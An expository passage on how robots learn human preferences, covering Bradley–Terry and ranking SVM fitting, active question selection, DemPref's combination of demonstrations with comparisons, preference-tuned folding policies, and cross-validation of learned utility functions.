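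In this invented example, each shirt has two features. Shirt A has features (0.7, 0.9), shirt B has (0.8, 0.5), and the current weights are (2, 1). The utilities are 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3 for A and 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 for B, so the model gives A a 55% chance of being chosen. Suppose 7 of 10 raters choose A, about 1.5 more than the model predicts. A's features minus B's are (−0.1, 0.4), and multiplying by 1.5 gives a gradient of (−0.15, 0.60). One step of size 1 moves the weights to about (1.85, 1.60) and raises A's chance to about 61%.

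Further steps bring the chance to 70%, with weights of about (1.62, 2.52). Many other weights would fit just as well, because a single pair fixes only one combination of the two weights. The weights the fitting reaches depend on where it starts. Determining both weights requires showing raters pairs that differ in other ways. If all ten raters had chosen A, the weights would grow without limit, because the model's predicted chance can approach 100% but never reach it. Researchers prevent this with a penalty on large weights or a prior.

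The model assumes that people make more mistakes when the two options are closer in utility, and that nothing else about the options affects the error rate. If two shirts have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, whether they are nearly identical or very different. When people compare whole trajectories, the usual version also assumes that they judge by total utility. A rival model assumes that they judge by regret, which is how far each choice in a trajectory fell short of the best one available.

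*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) multiplies the utilities by a rationality coefficient, which is higher for people who choose more consistently. Comparisons alone can't separate this coefficient from the size of the weights, because doubling the coefficient and halving the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Demonstrations similarly can't separate steady control of the robot from strong preferences.

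### The ranking SVM

A ranking SVM looks for weights that put each winner ahead of its loser by at least one point. It solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σξ

subject to w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0, for each answer that prefers a to b

Each answer has its own slack, ξ, which measures how far the winner falls short of a one-point lead. The slack is 0 if the lead is at least one point, between 0 and 1 if the order is right but the lead is smaller, and above 1 if the order is wrong. ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Without the first term, the method could produce a one-point lead for any correctly ordered pair by scaling up the weights. The constant C sets the penalty for slack.

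Joachims developed this version for search engines. If someone clicks the seventh result but not the second, fourth, fifth or sixth, they probably found the seventh more relevant than those. Ideally, the fitted function would put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order, which is the same as maximising Kendall's rank correlation. Joachims notes that finding the weights that do this is too hard to compute in general, so the SVM minimises total slack instead, a problem in which any local minimum is also a global one. This amounts to training an ordinary support vector machine on the differences between winners' and losers' features.

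For the same two shirts and ten raters, weights of (2, 1) put A ahead by 0.2, so each of the seven answers for A has a slack of 0.8 and each of the three for B has a slack of 1.2. If C is at least about 1.5, the best weights are roughly (−0.59, 2.35), which put A ahead by exactly 1. The first weight is negative only because B, which fewer raters chose, has more of that feature. Like Bradley–Terry fitting, the ranking SVM needs a greater variety of pairs before its weights can be interpreted with much confidence.

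### When the two methods disagree

The ranking SVM keeps less information than the Bradley–Terry model about the size of a majority. If 9 of 10 raters chose A instead of 7, the fitted Bradley–Terry difference would rise from 0.85 to 2.20, while the ranking SVM's would stay at 1 for any C above 1.5. The size of the difference matters when a robot has to choose between a risky fold and a safe one, but not when it only has to pick the better of two finished shirts.

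The two methods can also rank shirts differently. Suppose ten people compare each pair among three shirts, and the features let each shirt's utility take any value.

| Comparison | Votes | Bradley–Terry difference | Ranking SVM difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 to 4 | −0.31 | 0 |
| A over C | 6 to 4 | 1.24 | 1 |
| B over C | 10 to 0 | 1.55 | 1 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other shirts, yet Bradley–Terry ranks B first. It treats B's unanimous win over C as strong evidence that B is much better than C, while A beat C only narrowly. The ranking SVM (with a large penalty parameter) gives B no further credit once B scores one point above C, so A and B tie. These votes (also invented) show that even without a cycle, disagreement between raters can make the choice of method matter.

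Both utility functions represent preferences less accurately when the answers form a cycle. If 9 of 10 raters prefer A to B, 9 prefer B to C and 9 prefer C to A, both methods give all three shirts the same utility. The feature differences around the cycle add up to zero, so their effects on the weights cancel out. If only 6 prefer C to A, both methods rank A first, B second and C last, which contradicts the majority's preference for C over A. Bradley–Terry also gives A only a 60% chance of beating B, although 90% of the raters chose A. Neither method's output shows whether the answers contain a cycle, so a researcher has to check the answers for one.

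Some preferences that look inconsistent can be represented by adding a feature to the utility function. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes preferences as often intransitive and dependent on context. In its example, a person prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle her. These preferences can still be transitive. A linear function with one weight for speed and one for silence will rank the fast, silent robot first, but adding a third feature that equals 1 only when the robot is both fast and silent can correct this.

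### Treating people as a comparator

In their apple study, Kingston and Egerstedt treated their raters as a single comparator, a device that takes in two items and puts them in order, and tried to recover the rating function inside it. They assumed that the raters broadly agreed and that the answers contained no cycles, then required a cost function (lower is better) to reproduce every answer exactly. An answer that follows from others can be dropped. For example, if apple 2 beat apple 3 and apple 3 beat apple 4, the answer that 2 beat 4 adds no information.

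Kingston and Egerstedt described each apple by 15 features, including colour, size, roundness and stem length. The fitted function used only five: the amount of green (weight 0.28), width (0.28), stem length (0.20), brightness (0.19) and hue (0.05). Comparisons among only nine apples can determine at most eight combinations of the 15 weights, so this result doesn't show that people ignore roundness. They also didn't check the function on other apples, the kind of test that Gritsenko and Berenson ran for a robot moving a wheel.

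Their second kind of cost function scores an item by its distance from an unknown ideal. This suits features such as the width of a folded shirt, where a linear function would always favor wider shirts or always favor narrower ones. If a rater prefers A to B, the ideal must be closer to A, so it lies on A's side of the plane halfway between them. Each new answer rules out more of the space. Kingston and Egerstedt proved that a simple procedure eventually finds the ideal if the pairs are random and the answers are always correct. Whenever an answer contradicts the current guess, the procedure moves the guess to the correct side of the plane. It doesn't need to store earlier answers.

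In *Motion Preference Learning*, Kingston and Egerstedt later dropped the requirement that the answers be consistent. If any ideal points fit every answer, they choose the one farthest from contradicting any of them. If none do, they choose the point whose worst contradiction is smallest. One careless answer can therefore move the result a long way, whereas Bradley–Terry and the ranking SVM add up errors over all the answers. The researchers tried the method on 25 people, who made 20 comparisons between 12 animated amoebas to say which moved more like a human dancer. The answers were consistent, so the experiment did not test how well the method handles inconsistent ones.

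### Choosing the next question

Bıyık points out that a comparison carries much less information than a demonstration, which records what a person did at every moment. A choice between two options yields at most one bit. Active querying uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, with the aim of getting as much information as possible from each answer. The best sequence of questions is in general too hard to compute, so most methods choose the best next question and repeat.

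One popular approach, volume removal, selects the question whose answer should rule out as many candidate weights as possible. Bıyık and colleagues showed that this can produce questions people can't answer reliably. To find out how fast a robot should reach for a plate, the method might have someone choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, since that splits the range in half, but nobody could tell the two apart. They also proved that showing the same trajectory twice gets the best possible score. The method had worked in earlier studies because the software usually stopped at some other question before finding that one.

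They recommended information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if we knew the weights

Suppose every candidate set of weights predicts a 50–50 split between two shirts, A and B. We are one bit unsure of the rater's answer and would still be if we knew the weights, so the information gain is zero. Now suppose half the candidates predict that the rater will almost certainly pick A, and the other half B. We are again one bit unsure, but knowing the weights would remove nearly all of that uncertainty, so the gain is nearly one bit. The rater will also find the second question easier, because she has a clear preference whichever half is right.

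Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. People found the information gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The robot stops asking when even the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify the rater's time. Someone has to set that threshold, in bits per minute.

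In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) focus the questions on what the robot didn't learn from earlier teaching. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The method keeps what the robot learned about the laptop, treats all weights on distance from people as equally plausible, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. Information gain then favours pairs that differ in distance from people. The robot also tells the rater to concentrate on that feature.

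In simulations, this starting point beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the starting point and the explanations each improved the learned weights, and they worked better together. The explanations also carry a risk, because the model then assumes that the rater ignored every other feature. If one of the two robots also swings close to the laptop and she rates it lower for that, the method will attribute her answer to distance from people.

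A fair test of the fitted function needs a separate random sample of pairs. Active querying chooses pairs the robot found hard to predict, so the robot's success rate on them is a poor estimate of its success rate on ordinary pairs.

### What full rankings add

Ranking several shirts gives more information than choosing between two. Three shirts have six possible orders, and five have 120. The usual model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, treats each one as a series of choices. The rater picks the best shirt, then the best of the rest, and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(U). With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model, as *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) shows.

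If we add a third shirt, C, with a utility of 1.5, to A (2.3) and B (2.1), the chance of picking A first is 44%. The chance of then picking B over C is 65%, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 28%.

We could instead break the ranking into three pairs and fit them with Bradley–Terry. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that this keeps the data but loses the joint structure of the ranking. In the example, three independent answers would agree with the order A, B, C only 24% of the time, because the pairwise model assigns 22% of the probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain. A long ranking also breaks into a great many pairs, which is why *HALO* (2025), which learns how a robot should move around people and obstacles, fits Plackett–Luce to ranked lists of possible movements.

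Rankings are especially useful when the raters want different things. Suppose half of them rank three shirts A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. If each person anonymously compares just one pair, every pair will split 50–50, as it would if nobody had a preference. Full rankings would reveal two opposing groups. A single function fitted to everyone's answers may suit nobody. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves, one nearly full, one used for cooked meals and one for toys.

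Their method learns several utility functions at once, along with the share of answers that comes from each. With rankings of K items and unlimited data, it is guaranteed to separate up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! functions (the factorial of (K − 2)/2 rounded down), which is two for rankings of six items and six for rankings of eight. Shorter rankings may be enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. Six videos are a lot to keep in mind, so a researcher has to balance the extra information in longer rankings against the quality of the answers.

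### Fitting a utility function or searching for good behaviour

A robot can also use rankings to search directly for behaviour a person likes, without working out her utility function. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. The direct search uses CMA-ES, an algorithm that generates candidate movements spread around a central one. The user ranks a few of them, without giving numerical scores, and the algorithm moves the centre towards her favourites and widens the spread in promising directions.

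Each approach has a weakness that users notice. Information gain selects movements that the current utility function doesn't distinguish, so the robot may keep showing a user mediocre but informative options even when it has nearly learned what she wants. Direct search shows better and better movements, but they soon look so alike that she struggles to rank them. Dennler and colleagues combined the two approaches in a hybrid that draws many candidates from the search cloud, sorts them into clusters and shows the centre of each, so the options are both promising and distinct.

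They first tested the methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. To compare accuracy, they also estimated utility weights from the rankings each method collected. The table gives the average match between the estimated and true weights over the 30 rounds, where 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction.

| Number of features | Information gain | Direct search | Hybrid |
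|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain did best with four features, and again in four simulated robot tasks that also used four features. The hybrid did best with 16 or more. With 32 features, information gain took over six seconds to choose each question, while the hybrid took about 0.005 seconds. These results therefore give little reason to abandon information gain for the sake of accuracy when a folded shirt is described by a handful of measured features.

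People still preferred the hybrid in a study where fourteen participants taught one robot how to hand them objects and another how to express emotions, ranking three movements at a time. They found the hybrid easier to use than direct search and thought it adapted to them better than either alternative. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the study could not show whether the hybrid also learned those weights more accurately.

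Direct search on its own gives the robot a movement the person likes, such as a good way to hand her a cup, but no score for choosing another movement if the cup is larger or something blocks the way. This is also the main drawback of copying a demonstration.

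## What is gained by combining demonstrations with comparisons?

Demonstrations carry more information than comparisons, but they are hard to give on a robot arm that has more joints than the joystick has directions. The Stanford AI Lab describes an experienced robot operator who tried to steer an arm around an obstacle to a black pad, but the arm moved jerkily and never quite reached the pad.

Even a skilful demonstration may not show what someone wants from a robot. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted a self-driving car to be less aggressive than their own driving. A car trained on recordings of how they drive would be too aggressive for them, but with comparisons they can choose how they want the car itself to drive.

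### How DemPref works

In 2019, Palan and colleagues combined the two sources in a method called DemPref. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, gave it a better way of choosing questions and a rule for when to stop. Both versions assume a linear utility function with known features and a weight vector no longer than 1. As in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the robot keeps a probability for each set of weights. The later version works as follows:

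1. A person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The robot calculates how probable each set of weights is in the light of those demonstrations.
3. It looks for the question with the highest information gain, minus the cost of asking.
4. If even the best question costs more than it is worth, the robot stops.
5. Otherwise it shows the person the two movements, updates the probabilities with her answer and goes back to step 3.

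The updates follow Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability that those weights gave to the new evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After all the demonstrations and answers, the combined distribution, or posterior, is

P(w | D, q) ∝ P(w) · exp(βᴰ w·Σφ(τ)) · Πⱼ P(qⱼ | Qⱼ, w)

D is the set of demonstrations, Σφ(τ) is the sum of their features, Qⱼ is the j-th question and qⱼ is its answer. ∝ means "proportional to", and Π means the product over all the questions. Under the prior, P(w), all weights up to length 1 are equally plausible. The factor for each answer is its Bradley–Terry probability, with the difference in utility multiplied by a parameter βᴿ.

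The two confidence parameters, βᴰ and βᴿ, set how much weight the robot gives to demonstrations and answers, respectively. At zero, the robot ignores that source, and a higher value makes each demonstration or answer shift the probabilities more. Palan and colleagues write out βᴿ, while Bıyık and colleagues leave it out of their main formulas, which is the same as setting it to 1. They set βᴰ to 0.02 in most experiments, and to 0.2 in one where the demonstration was perfect by design.

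Suppose, to take an invented example, that only three sets of weights for straightness and smoothness are possible: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). Both features are zero for an average fold. A person demonstrates a fold with features (2, 1). She then sees a straight but creased shirt, (2, 0), and a crooked but smooth one, (0, 2), and picks the smooth one. With βᴿ at 1, the rounded probabilities are:

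| What she cares about | Demonstration only, βᴰ = 0.5 | With her answer | Demonstration only, βᴰ = 2 | With her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightness only | 38% | 10% | 42% | 14% |
| Both equally | 40% | 45% | 52% | 72% |
| Smoothness only | 23% | 45% | 6% | 14% |

When the robot has little confidence in the demonstration, it can't tell whether she cares about smoothness alone or about both, but with more confidence it infers that she probably cares about both.

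DemPref simplifies its demonstration term by leaving out Z, the sum over all possible trajectories used in maximum entropy fitting. The robot therefore never compares the demonstration with other things the person could have done, and favours whichever features the demonstration has a lot of. If one feature is the distance from the target, which is never negative, even a good demonstration will push its weight in the wrong direction unless the designer rescales the feature first. That is why zero means an average fold in the example.

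A proof supports the stopping rule in step 4 by showing that if the best question available now isn't worth the effort of answering, no series of future questions is either. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a series can't be expected to gain more information per question than the best one available now. Effort can be measured by how long an answer takes or how hard the question is to understand. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues treated questions as less effort when the two options differed mainly in one feature, and the rule stopped close to the best moment in all four tasks they tried.

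### Why demonstrations come first

The order of demonstrations and questions matters only because the robot chooses its questions, since Bayes' rule gives the same posterior from the same evidence in any order. After seeing a demonstration, the robot can ask about whatever the demonstration left open, whereas if it asks first, it may ask about something the demonstration would have shown anyway. Bıyık and colleagues proved that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions.

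The proof counts the information in the demonstrations first under both orders, then compares how much the answers add. It assumes people would give the same demonstrations either way. That may be false, since watching 30 robot movements first might change someone's mind about what a good one looks like. It also assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the current question, and that the robot's models of demonstrations and answers are correct.

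The argument is conclusive for a single question, because the robot picks the best question given what it knows. It is weaker for several questions, because Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that picking them one at a time is not guaranteed to come close to the best series.

In practice the order made little difference. Bıyık and colleagues ran simulations in four tasks, using one demonstration and 15 questions, and repeated this with 100 different utility functions. The learned weights were consistently but only slightly closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy far more, especially during the first few questions.

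The theorem shows where to put demonstrations that people will give anyway, but not which kind of feedback to ask for. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied that choice with simulated users who moved around a grid of coloured squares. Demonstrations were more informative when the users were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when the users were very unreliable, even though they were equally unreliable at both kinds of feedback. A person acting almost at random can do many things, most of which reveal little about her preferences. A comparison limits her to two options, and the robot can choose a pair that makes her answer informative. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise against always starting with demonstrations.

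### Tests with simulated users and with people

Palan and colleagues first tried DemPref on simulated users in three tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a target with a Fetch robot arm. With one demonstration and ten answers, the robot estimated the weights as accurately as it did with no demonstration and 30 answers in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the reaching task.

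Learning from three demonstrations worked better than learning from one in the landing task and, early on, in driving, but in the reaching task the robot learned more slowly from three than from one. Software produced these demonstrations, and Palan and colleagues think the ones for reaching were of poorer quality. DemPref counts each demonstration as independent evidence, so it treats three with a similar flaw as three times as much evidence for the wrong utility function.

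A variant called iterated correction makes better use of a poor demonstration. In each question, the person ranks her demonstration and two new movements, and her top choice replaces the demonstration in the next question. With a poor first demonstration, ten of these questions achieved more than 25 ordinary ones did for driving, and matched about 20 for landing. The advantage was smaller with a good first demonstration, when ten questions matched about 20 ordinary ones for driving and about 15 for landing.

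Fifteen people, six of whom had worked with robots before, then taught a real Fetch arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person taught it twice, once using inverse reinforcement learning alone, with five keyboard demonstrations, and once using DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions. With simulated users, these two amounts of input had produced about the same accuracy. The robot practised in simulation with each learned function, then made three attempts in a layout it had not trained on.

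People judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref for a similar task. Both results were statistically significant (p = 0.02). The other robot often didn't try to reach the target. Its utility function put so much weight on avoiding the block that, when the block stood closer than in training, the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the target.

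However, DemPref was no easier to use (p = 0.30). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants spent more than 11 minutes waiting. One participant remarked that the five demonstrations had taken less time. Bıyık and colleagues later sped up the search by having the robot choose from 500,000 questions prepared in advance.

Nobody in this study taught the robot with comparisons alone, so the study shows only that comparisons can make up for clumsy demonstrations. The evidence that demonstrations reduce the number of questions needed comes from simulations. Using a keyboard to control the arm also put demonstrations at a disadvantage, and guiding it by hand might have narrowed the gap.

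### Comparisons as constraints

In *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, Arenz and Neumann start from maximum entropy fitting and treat each comparison as a condition on the weights. If a rater prefers a to b, w·φ(a) must be at least as large as w·φ(b). Among the weights that meet every condition, the method picks those that make the demonstrations most probable.

Star ratings work in a similar way. The method places an adjustable threshold between the three-star and four-star shirts. No three-star shirt may score above it, and no four-star shirt may score below it. The number of conditions then grows only in proportion to the number of shirts, whereas comparing every three-star shirt with every four-star shirt would require a condition for each pair. The algorithm cycles through adjusting the weights, moving the thresholds and increasing the penalty for any condition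 that is still violated.

Arenz and Neumann tested the method on two grids, without human participants. On the 8-by-8 grid, they used two demonstrations and feedback calculated from the true utility function. Adding either comparisons or ratings recovered the true function closely, but it took many of them. By the end, the algorithm had 10,000 comparisons between random trajectories, and only about 60 of them constrained the weights. This is a good argument for choosing questions carefully, as DemPref does. On the larger grid, with tens of thousands of comparisons and ratings, fitting took 40 to 60 times as long as with demonstrations alone.

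### Combining the sources without a list of features

DemPref and the constraint method both need a list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey avoid needing one by training three neural networks to score the robot's state directly, then averaging their scores. They also use corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving.

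The software converts demonstrations and corrections into comparisons. For a demonstration, it adds smooth random deviations to the recorded path and trains the networks to score the original above these altered versions. For a correction, it trains them to score the corrected stretch of movement above both the robot's own attempt and altered versions of the correction. The networks use the Bradley–Terry model to learn from these and from ordinary comparisons, and the robot then calculates the path with the highest score.

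Mixing types of feedback helped even when the total amount stayed the same. In simulated tasks where a robot arm carried a cup of coffee, the robot learned better from two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than from six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. With this mixture, the method did about as well as one that was given all the relevant features.

Mehta and Losey also compared their method with DemPref on 500 simulated users, who each gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. Three features mattered: the distance from a bowl, the distance from a ball and the height above the table. DemPref did better when it was given all three. When one was missing, DemPref got worse as it received more answers, because it fitted every answer using only the other two. Mehta and Losey's method, which was given no features, ended up doing better in that case.

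Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup low over a table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person used four methods, with six inputs for each. The combined method came closer to the ideal movement than two of the other methods in every task. It beat the third, which copies people's movements directly, only in the task of keeping away from the person. Participants rated the combined method as learning best but no easier to teach. Session length may have influenced their ratings, since sessions took about ten minutes with the combined method and more than 15 with the two methods it beat in every task.

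Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also turned demonstrations into comparisons, by assuming that a demonstration is better than random behaviour. They learned a separate function from each of six kinds of simulated feedback, in ten simulated environments. When the feedback had no errors, descriptions of which kinds of situation are good or bad generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Each function was learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback, far more than most people would give, so these results are a weak guide to small surveys.

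### When the sources disagree

Combining sources could do harm if a person's demonstrations conflict with her survey answers. All these methods still produce a single utility function in that case, but in different ways.

When demonstrations and comparisons disagree, the outcome in DemPref depends on the confidence parameters and the amount of evidence from each source. The result is often a compromise, as in the table above, because the formula assumes that both sources reflect the same weights. A compromise is reasonable if the demonstration was a slightly clumsy version of what the person wanted, but wrong for someone who drives aggressively and wants a cautious car. Her car would still be too aggressive, and further demonstrations would make it worse. Iterated correction reduces this problem by letting her rank her own demonstration below the robot's movements.

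Much therefore depends on the confidence parameters. Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating them by giving people a known goal and seeing how well their feedback matches it. They tried this with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals on a grid. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating the parameter, rather than using a default of 1, improved what the robot learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimation helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

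When in doubt, it is safer to set the parameters too low than too high. If a person makes a mistake, a robot with parameters set too high treats it as strong evidence against her true preferences, while one with parameters set too low just stays unsure for longer. But no value can correct every bias. In simulations, estimating the parameter helped with short-sighted users, but not with users who were too optimistic about the results of their actions.

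Arenz and Neumann's method gives comparisons priority over demonstrations, using demonstrations only to choose among weights that fit every comparison. This works badly when comparisons contradict one another. If seven raters prefer shirt A and three prefer shirt B, the conditions require A to score at least as high as B and B at least as high as A. The two shirts must therefore tie, even though most raters preferred A. Their tests did not reveal this weakness because the simulated feedback was always consistent.

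In Mehta and Losey's method, the balance between sources depends on how many comparisons the software draws from each, and they gave all three sources equal weight. They describe a person who can't reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short, though she could still recognise a movement that goes all the way. Ideally the robot would infer that her demonstrations are biased and her comparisons are not, but Mehta and Losey leave that to future research.

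When the two sources clearly conflict, the comparisons are usually more reliable, because they concern what the robot should do, while demonstrations also depend on what the person can do. The exception is when raters miss something, such as a can hitting the table in a video. A designer can look for a conflict by fitting one utility function to the demonstrations and another to the comparisons, then checking whether they rank the same shirts differently.

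### Folding clothes without an explicit utility function

Some recent work uses preferences to train a robot's policy directly. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) does this for folding clothes. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them, step by step, into a series of movements that suits the robot's camera images. The researchers trained one on 100 demonstrations of one folding style, then tuned it towards another style with 60 preferred and 60 rejected demonstrations. The rejected demonstrations were also successful folds, but in a different style from the preferred ones. Each garment had three styles, which took turns as the preferred style, the rejected style and the starting point.

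Moletta and her co-authors compared five ways of training. Plain diffusion trains only on the preferred demonstrations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of demonstrations, and tunes the policy to reproduce the preferred one more accurately than the starting policy does and the rejected one less accurately. Relative preference optimisation (RPO) compares each preferred demonstration with many rejected ones, and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses a label of good or bad for each demonstration instead of pairs. Their own method, RKO, also uses these labels, but gives the most weight to good and bad demonstrations that resemble each other.

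Two robot arms folded real trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, though the trousers needed only one arm. Each method had ten attempts at each style. An attempt scored between 0 and 1, depending on how many of the style's picking and placing steps the robot completed correctly. These are the averages over the three styles:

| Garment | Plain diffusion | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
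| Trousers | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Sleeves | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| T-shirt | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

RKO was the only method to beat plain diffusion on all nine combinations of garment and style. It had the top score on four, KTO on three and RPO on two. On sleeves and T-shirts it did no better than KTO, so its extra emphasis on lookalikes helped mainly on trousers. Scores varied widely between attempts, with standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.37 for RKO, and ten attempts are too few for small differences to be reliable.

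In a second experiment, Moletta and colleagues varied the number of preferred demonstrations from 20 to 95 for one style of trousers and one of sleeves. They estimated an 87% probability that RKO is better than plain diffusion for trousers and 70% for sleeves, counting a score of at least 0.75 as a success. But with only 20 demonstrations, RKO did worst of all on trousers. They suspect that it had too few examples of either kind to tell preferred demonstrations from the others.

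This is appealing in practice because recordings of an unwanted style become useful. But the robot has no readable weights on features such as symmetry. Palan and colleagues could explain why their arm didn't reach for the target because they could see the weight on avoiding the block. If a tuned diffusion policy keeps leaving one sleeve crooked, an engineer can't tell whether it undervalues symmetry or lacks the skill, and can't raise the weight on symmetry to find out.

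RKO calculates a kind of score during training, based on how much more accurately the tuned policy reproduces a recorded movement than the starting policy does. The score applies only to this robot's movements as its own cameras record them, so it can't rank two finished shirts on a table or help a robot with different arms. Mehta and Losey's networks are in between, since they can score any path the arm might take but have no readable weights.

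Without a utility function, it is also harder to check the robot against people's preferences. Moletta and colleagues measured whether the robot followed the steps of a chosen style, but did not have anyone judge the folded clothes. A robot could score 1 on this measure and still fold a shirt in a way its owner dislikes.

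## Does the learned utility hold for cases it was not fitted to?

A function with enough adjustable numbers can match every answer in a survey and still give the wrong utility for a new shirt. Cross-validation can reveal this by testing the function on data left out of the fit. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into k equal parts, usually five or ten, and leaves out each part in turn. Leave-one-out cross-validation leaves out a single case each time, so 32 cases take 32 fits. It suits small surveys because each fit uses all the data except one case.

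### What to leave out

With preference data, a "case" can mean several things, and each choice tests something different.

| Left out | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| Pairs | Whether the function can fill in missing comparisons between shirts in the training data |
| Shirts, with all their pairs | Whether it can rank new folds of familiar garments |
| A type of garment | Whether weights learned from shirts also work for trousers |
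| A person | Whether it suits someone who answered none of the questions |
| A task | Whether it carries over from folding to, say, stacking plates |

Leaving out random pairs is the easiest test design, but also the most misleading. Suppose a rater compares all 190 pairs among 20 shirts without contradicting herself, and we test a model on each pair after fitting it to the other 189. The model uses no features of the shirts and only stores a rank for each one. If we leave out the comparison between the third-best and fifth-best shirts, the model still ranks them correctly, because the rater preferred the third to the fourth and the fourth to the fifth. It has to guess only for the 19 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. On average it gets 171 + 9.5 of the 190 pairs right, or 95%, but it has no basis for judging a 21st shirt.

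The leak is smaller for a linear function with three weights, which are too few to memorise many individual shirts. A neural network has enough parameters to memorise them, since a shirt's exact measurements can identify it.

To close the leak, we leave out shirts instead of pairs. Holding back four of the 20 shirts at a time leaves 120 pairs for training, six pairs that compare two new shirts, and 64 that compare a new shirt with an old one. Those 64 pairs must also stay out of the training data, but they can serve as an easier test, because the function has already been fitted to one shirt in each pair. Over all five rounds, only 30 of the 190 pairs compare two new shirts, so the stricter test gives a less precise result. We should likewise hold out whole videos instead of individual states, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

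Information about the held-out shirts can also leak into the model through decisions made before the split. If an engineer tries 50 features on the whole data set and keeps the three that work best, her choice already depends on the held-out shirts. To prevent this, she has to repeat the selection in each round, using only that round's training data.

### Thirty-two ways to move a wheel

A small experiment from 2014 shows how much accuracy can drop on new cases. Gritsenko and Berenson, in *Learning Cost Functions For Motion Planning From Human Preferences*, used planning software to generate 32 ways for a simulated two-armed robot to take a wheel off a car and put it down in front. A human judge watched the movements in pairs and picked the better one. A merge sort, which combines short ordered lists into longer ones, turned these choices into a single ranking, using at most 129 of the 496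 possible comparisons. It saves time by skipping comparisons that earlier answers have settled, but this means it cannot reveal cycles in the judge's preferences or changes of mind.

Gritsenko and Berenson started with three features, which were the movement's duration, the distance the wheel travelled and the robot's distance from obstacles. An automatic selection step dropped duration. They then divided the ranking into four classes and fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. Unlike a linear function, a tree can represent the rule that distance from obstacles matters a lot when it is small and hardly at all beyond some threshold. On 10,000 artificial cases ranked by a rule of this kind, the tree chose the right class 99.96% of the time. A related tree, with a linear formula at the end of each branch, predicted a score between 0 and 1 instead of a class.

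The human ranking was harder to predict:

| Measure | Training data | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 90.62% | 68.75% |
| Correlation with the human ranking | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Relative absolute error | 41.7% | 48.6% |

The relative absolute error compares the model's errors with those from always predicting the average score. The next table shows the classifier's errors under leave-one-out cross-validation, with the four classes in rank order.

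| Class in the human ranking | Predicted a | Predicted b | Predicted c | Predicted d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The diagonal adds up to 22 correct out of 32. Eight of the ten errors fall in a neighbouring class, which Gritsenko and Berenson take as a sign that the model was nearly right. They suggest that noise in the human choices or the small data set caused the errors. But eight of the ten errors also concern classes b and c, which have neighbours on both sides. If the tree had made the same number of errors in each class but picked the wrong class at random, about six of the ten would still have fallen in a neighbouring class.

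A rough 95% interval for the accuracy is 51% to 82%. Guessing would give 25%, so the tree had learned something, but 32 cases are too few to say whether it was mediocre or fairly good.
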